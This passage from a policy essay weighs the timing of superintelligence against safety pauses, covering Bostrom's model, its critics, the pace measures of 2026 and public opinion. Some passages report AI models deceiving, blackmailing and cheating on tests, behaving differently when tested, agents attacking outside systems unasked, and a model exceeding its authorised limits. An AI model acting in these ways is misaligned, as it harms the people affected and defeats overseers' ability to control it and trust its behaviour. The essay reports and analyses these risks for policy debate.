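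Jones also found that the planner accepts far more risk if AI lowers death rates, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. People who are already comfortable therefore have much less reason to accept that risk for post-scarcity than for a cure for aging.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, but the head of an AI company could take this risk for eight billion people without asking them. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. He wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches a superintelligence. People who would die during a delay might answer that nobody asked them about the delay either, but a vote would let them make that case.

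He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He thinks the average person would accept less than a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Readers of Bostrom's paper similarly said that people also want their children to be happy, humanity to continue, and the world to remain one they can understand.

Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes. He argues that the effects of concern for family roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. That may be true, but it doesn't apply to the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

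One reader tested how much a small concern for the future would matter by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch on purely person-affecting grounds is after about 9 years, when the risk is 32% and people can expect to live 774 more years on average. If they give up a tenth of those years, they can wait about 22 years, which halves the risk to 16%. So even people who care mainly about themselves might wait more than twice as long.

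Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of morality. He compares it to one party in a "moral parliament", in which several moral views each get some weight, and thinks it useful to work out what each would recommend. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Their answer is stronger, because in the reader's test even a little concern for future people changes the result a great deal.

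Another reader compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Both produce the same average lifespan, so the simplest model treats them as equally good. Most people would find the plan monstrous, yet it would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that the model estimates only what raises life expectancy, and that he never called a 97% risk acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be worse than letting a dangerous technology develop, and that the plan would also be very unequal. These are good reasons to reject the plan, and also reasons not to judge a launch by average lifespan alone.

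An average also doesn't show who benefits. In the model, every survivor gets the same long life. If only one survivor in ten got it and the rest lived as long as they do now, launching would still raise the average at any risk below 77%, even though nine people in ten would face that risk and gain nothing. If one in a hundred got it, the limit would be 25%.

Häggström suspects that Bostrom has left himself a way to avoid responsibility. Politicians may read his conclusions as advice, but if anyone objects to them, Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does state in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he also writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and many people will read only the abstract.

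Finally, extinction may not be the worst outcome. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* criticises the paper for leaving out worse ones, and suggests people could easily imagine their political enemies winning permanently. A ruler who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone alive and never lose power. The simplest model counts this as a success unless *q*₁, the quality of life afterwards, is very low. If people's lives became worse than not living at all, extending them to 1,400 years would increase the harm.

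## What haste costs in human control

A ruler with a superintelligence that obeyed every order would fully control it, but everyone else would be at that ruler's mercy. So some people who worry about losing control to AI fear that humans won't be able to control the system, while others fear the power it would give whoever does control it. A fast route to AGI can lead to one of these outcomes without the other.

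### Three kinds of control

AI researchers usually use "human control" to mean people's ability to correct or stop an AI system. Political writers more often mean a spread of power among people, so that no person, company or government can dictate to the rest. The term can also mean a society's ability to choose its own direction, for instance by using elections and laws to decide which jobs machines should do.

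Suppose a company rushes to build an AGI that does exactly what its chief executive says. He can switch it off at any time, but he no longer needs employees who might refuse an order, and he commands more expert labour than any government. Giving everyone a copy instead would spread power more evenly, but nobody could recall the copies if they turned out to be dangerous.

Suppose a thousand companies each own an AGI with a working off-switch, and none of them dominates. Gwern argues that competition favours AI that acts without human approval. If so, AI would soon make most of the important decisions in the economy. Any company could switch its AI off, but the company would then go bankrupt. Voters who disliked the result would struggle to find anyone able to change it.

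In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei distinguishes the danger of an AI turning on people from the danger of a dictator using an obedient AI to seize power. Work on the first can worsen the second, because a dictator could use a perfectly obedient AI as an army. Aguirre concludes in *Keep The Future Human* that AGI would concentrate power in the people who controlled it or, if nobody did, in the AI itself.

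Some people hope to prevent this by letting anyone download and run AI models. Aguirre objects that users can usually remove the safety measures, and that free alternatives haven't ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google in operating systems. He would rather have publicly owned AI, a national fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens, and AI assistants with a duty to put their users first. These ideas would do more to spread the income from AI than control over it, since a government that owned the strongest AI could also abuse it.

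### Why speed makes control harder

Engineers train an AI model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Amodei compares training to growing something rather than building it, and the results can include deception, blackmail and cheating on tests. He rejects the theory that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek control over people. But he thinks a dangerous fault could arise in training and stay hidden during testing, because models can behave differently in different situations. A company in a hurry has less time to find such faults.

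Speed also matters because AI now does much of the work of building new AI. If each model designs the next, people may understand each generation less than the one before. In OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that the company already finds its models harder to monitor as they become more capable.

Governments have a similar problem, because a parliament that takes three years to pass a law can do little to steer a technology that changes every few months. In his June essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models while they were still debating it. The law entered into force in August 2024.

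### The argument for waiting

Aguirre argues that launching AGI too soon is a much bigger mistake than waiting too long, because people who lose control of it may never get another chance. If they wait until they can build it safely, its benefits will still be available, and he expects "almost everyone" to enjoy them.

Whether "almost everyone" is right depends on how long the delay lasts. At the present death rate, about 1.5% of the world's population would die during a two-year delay and 7.5% during a ten-year delay. A 50-year delay would be as final as a failed launch for most people now over 40, because they would die before it ended.

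If AGI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a ten-year wait would save lives overall only if it cut the risk of AGI killing everyone by more than 7.5 percentage points. Fewer people would die during the wait than this assumes AGI could have saved, because new treatments take time to test and deliver. The comparison also leaves out future generations and the risk of a permanent dictatorship. Aguirre's argument is strong for a short delay that researchers use well, but it gets weaker with every decade of waiting.

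### Who gains if the careful slow down?

Aguirre's argument holds only if nobody else builds AGI in the meantime. If only careful developers wait, a careless one may build it first, and people will have lost time without gaining safety. One reason Amodei gives for not stopping altogether is that an authoritarian state might take the lead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They follow by learning from American models, copying methods that others have already paid to test, and training on similar data. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it.

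Limits on computing power would take away more of the United States' lead, though less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If companies normally quadruple their computing power every year, giving up half of it sets them back by only six months. But that is nearly the whole present lead, so the United States would stay ahead only if Chinese companies slowed down too. According to ChinaTalk, they probably would, so the United States could regulate its own companies without a treaty.

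Chinese leaders may not believe that a slowdown is about safety. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". The least careful developer could also be American, and a company that pauses alone may be overtaken by another American company long before China catches up.

### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom's fears about secret military projects and oppressive enforcement apply especially to long pauses. He also warns that specialised AI could make the world more dangerous just before AGI arrives, by helping people make biological weapons or huge swarms of drones. A pause at that point would prolong the danger. This is a good reason to restrict some specialised AI tools as well as AGI, but a weaker reason to hurry, since AGI in the wrong hands could make the same weapons.

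A pause might also never end. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and promised to review the decision by 1990, but the suspension is still in force. Many people are glad of that, but it shows that a temporary ban can outlast its original terms if enough governments want to keep it. By contrast, in 1974 leading scientists called for a halt to some kinds of genetic engineering until they understood the risks, and within about two years American researchers were doing most of that work under new safety rules.

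The biologists had a limited question to answer and were eager to get back to work. Aguirre wants a guarantee that AGI will be safe. Nobody yet knows how to give one, and if nobody ever finds a way, the pause will be permanent. A pause that ended on a set date unless governments voted to extend it would reduce that danger, but it would also give companies a reason to wait for it to end without making anything safer.

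### Slowing down in 2026

Until 2026 the debate about pauses was mostly theoretical. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities should stop some of its work, and that other developers should stop related work. All would resume once they had adequate safeguards. Competition law is one obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

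*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Its 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked for the option of slowing down, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

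Amodei called for a pause in September because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because doing safety research on the models of that time was like studying human psychology in bacteria. By 2026 researchers had models worth studying, so they could make good use of the "extra year or two" he wanted.

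Under his plan, companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would next agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

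OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI later said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

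On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to check their work but made no commitment to slow down.

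### The proposals of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes laws to slow the leading companies. He would let regulators block the training or release of a model that passed certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he doesn't say what those levels should be.

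He also proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has begun with its own 14-day wait. The faster development is, the larger the proportional delay from a fixed wait. If each generation takes six months to build, a 14-day wait adds 8% to that time and a 90-day wait adds about 50%. If AI cut the work to one month, the same waits would add 47% and 300%. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

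Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic says it is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Outsiders can't tell from these measures of effort how much safer the next model will be.

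About nine such delays would add up to one of the years Amodei wanted. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued in the meantime. Anthropic could also afford to wait, having just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. A company running out of money might not do the same. Diario TI says that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

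In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports most of the proposed laws but doubts they would have much force. A company can write a risk report that satisfies an auditor without telling the auditor much. He also thinks companies have given outside evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, even the first of Amodei's three steps is incomplete.

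OpenAI responded the same day by proposing a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The company argues that an AI we can't understand could be beyond our control even if it shares our goals perfectly. Altman added on social media that society will have to decide how large an intelligence gap it is comfortable with, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Such a limit would protect a society's ability to choose its own direction, which an off-switch alone doesn't do.

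The limit would need a reliable measure of intelligence. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. But a company can use trial and error to train a model to carry out plans much better without making it better at predicting text. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss the abilities that matter most for control.

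The events of 2026 show that companies can give up some speed for safety, even when doing so hurts them. But the known pauses lasted weeks, and each company chose its own terms, so they are weak evidence that rivals could keep to a shared slowdown of a year or two.

### What the public wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The requirement for public support is close to Häggström's demand for majority consent.

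The institute also commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and "until proven safe" is an easy phrase to agree with, but a Gallup survey from the same year found a similar preference for caution. In that survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules.

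Neither question described the possible harms of a slower or faster pace. People might answer differently if they were told that a slower pace meant a sick parent would miss a cure, or that a faster one meant a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying. Americans are also unusually wary of AI. In an international survey in Stanford's *AI Index 2025*, 83% of people in China thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. American opinion can justify slowing down American companies, but it can't be treated as the consent of people in other countries.

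### Three courses compared

The table compares building AGI as fast as possible, delaying it by about two years for safety work, and building only tool AI until people can show that AGI is safe, which could take decades.

| | Full speed | Managed pace | Tool AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | No delay, but aid and cash don't need AGI | Some better crops arrive about two years later | Better crops depend on human breeders with tools |
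| Scarcity | Fastest route to post-scarcity | Post-scarcity about two years later | Basic needs still affordable, post-scarcity postponed |
| War | Greatest risk of a sudden shift in power | Smaller risk if rivals can check one another | Smallest risk if every major power complies |
| Aging | Earliest chance of a treatment | Up to 92 million more deaths | Possibly decades of delay, unless tools are enough |
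| Ability to correct or stop AI | Weakest | Better, if researchers use the time well | Strongest, if tools stay tools |
| Spread of power | The first company or state to succeed may dominate | A few companies and governments keep their lead | No AGI to dominate with, but enforcers gain power |
| Choice of direction | Mostly left to AI companies | More time for laws and elections | Kept open, if voters can lift the ban |

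The figure of 92 million deaths from a two-year delay is an upper limit, because it assumes that AGI would end all deaths from chronic disease, about 46 million a year, as soon as it arrived. If the first treatments took ten years and reached half of the patients, the delay would still lead to tens of millions of deaths, but most of them would come much later. Anyone who favours a managed pace has to believe that two years of safety work would prevent something worse than that.

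For hunger and basic poverty, a two-year delay to AGI matters much less than what governments do in those two years. If a government slowed down AGI and also cut food aid, the cut would harm hungry people far more than the delay.

The tool-only course is hardest to maintain in the case of war. If every other country gave up AGI, a country that secretly built it would gain a greater advantage than it would in an open race, so countries would be strongly tempted to cheat. Inspectors would have to watch computer chips and data centres around the world, perhaps for decades, which would give a great deal of power to whoever ran the inspections. A two-year slowdown is easier for rivals to accept, because a cheater would have less time to pull ahead and every country could expect to have AGI eventually.

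A government can reverse a cautious choice more easily than a rushed one. It can speed up after a managed pace or lift a ban on AGI, though both take political effort. After a rushed launch, it can slow down only if people can still stop the AI and whoever controls it lets them.
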